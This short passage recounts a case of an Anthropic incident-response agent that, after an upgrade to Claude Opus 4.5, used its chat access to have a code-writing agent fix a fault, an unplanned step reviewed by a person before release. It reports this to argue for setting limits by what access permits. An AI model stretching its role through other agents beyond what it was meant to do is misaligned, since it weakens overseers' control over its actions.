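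An agent's role can grow even when its permissions stay the same. Clinton describes an agent that helps Anthropic's staff respond to incidents. It could read logs, post in the company's chat system and draft documents, but it couldn't change code. In November 2025 the company moved it from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During an incident soon afterwards, the agent found the cause of the fault before the responsible person arrived. It then used the chat system to ask a second agent, which could write code, to fix it.

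A person reviewed the repair before it went live, so the safeguard worked. But nobody had planned for the first agent to commission code changes, and staff pieced together its reasoning only afterwards, from the logs. Anthropic has since made this cooperation between agents a regular part of its incident response, with people watching. Clinton advises setting limits by what an agent's access would allow, because the next model may be able to do things the present one can't. For the utility, that means treating its agent's permission to send messages as a possible route to everything the recipients can do.
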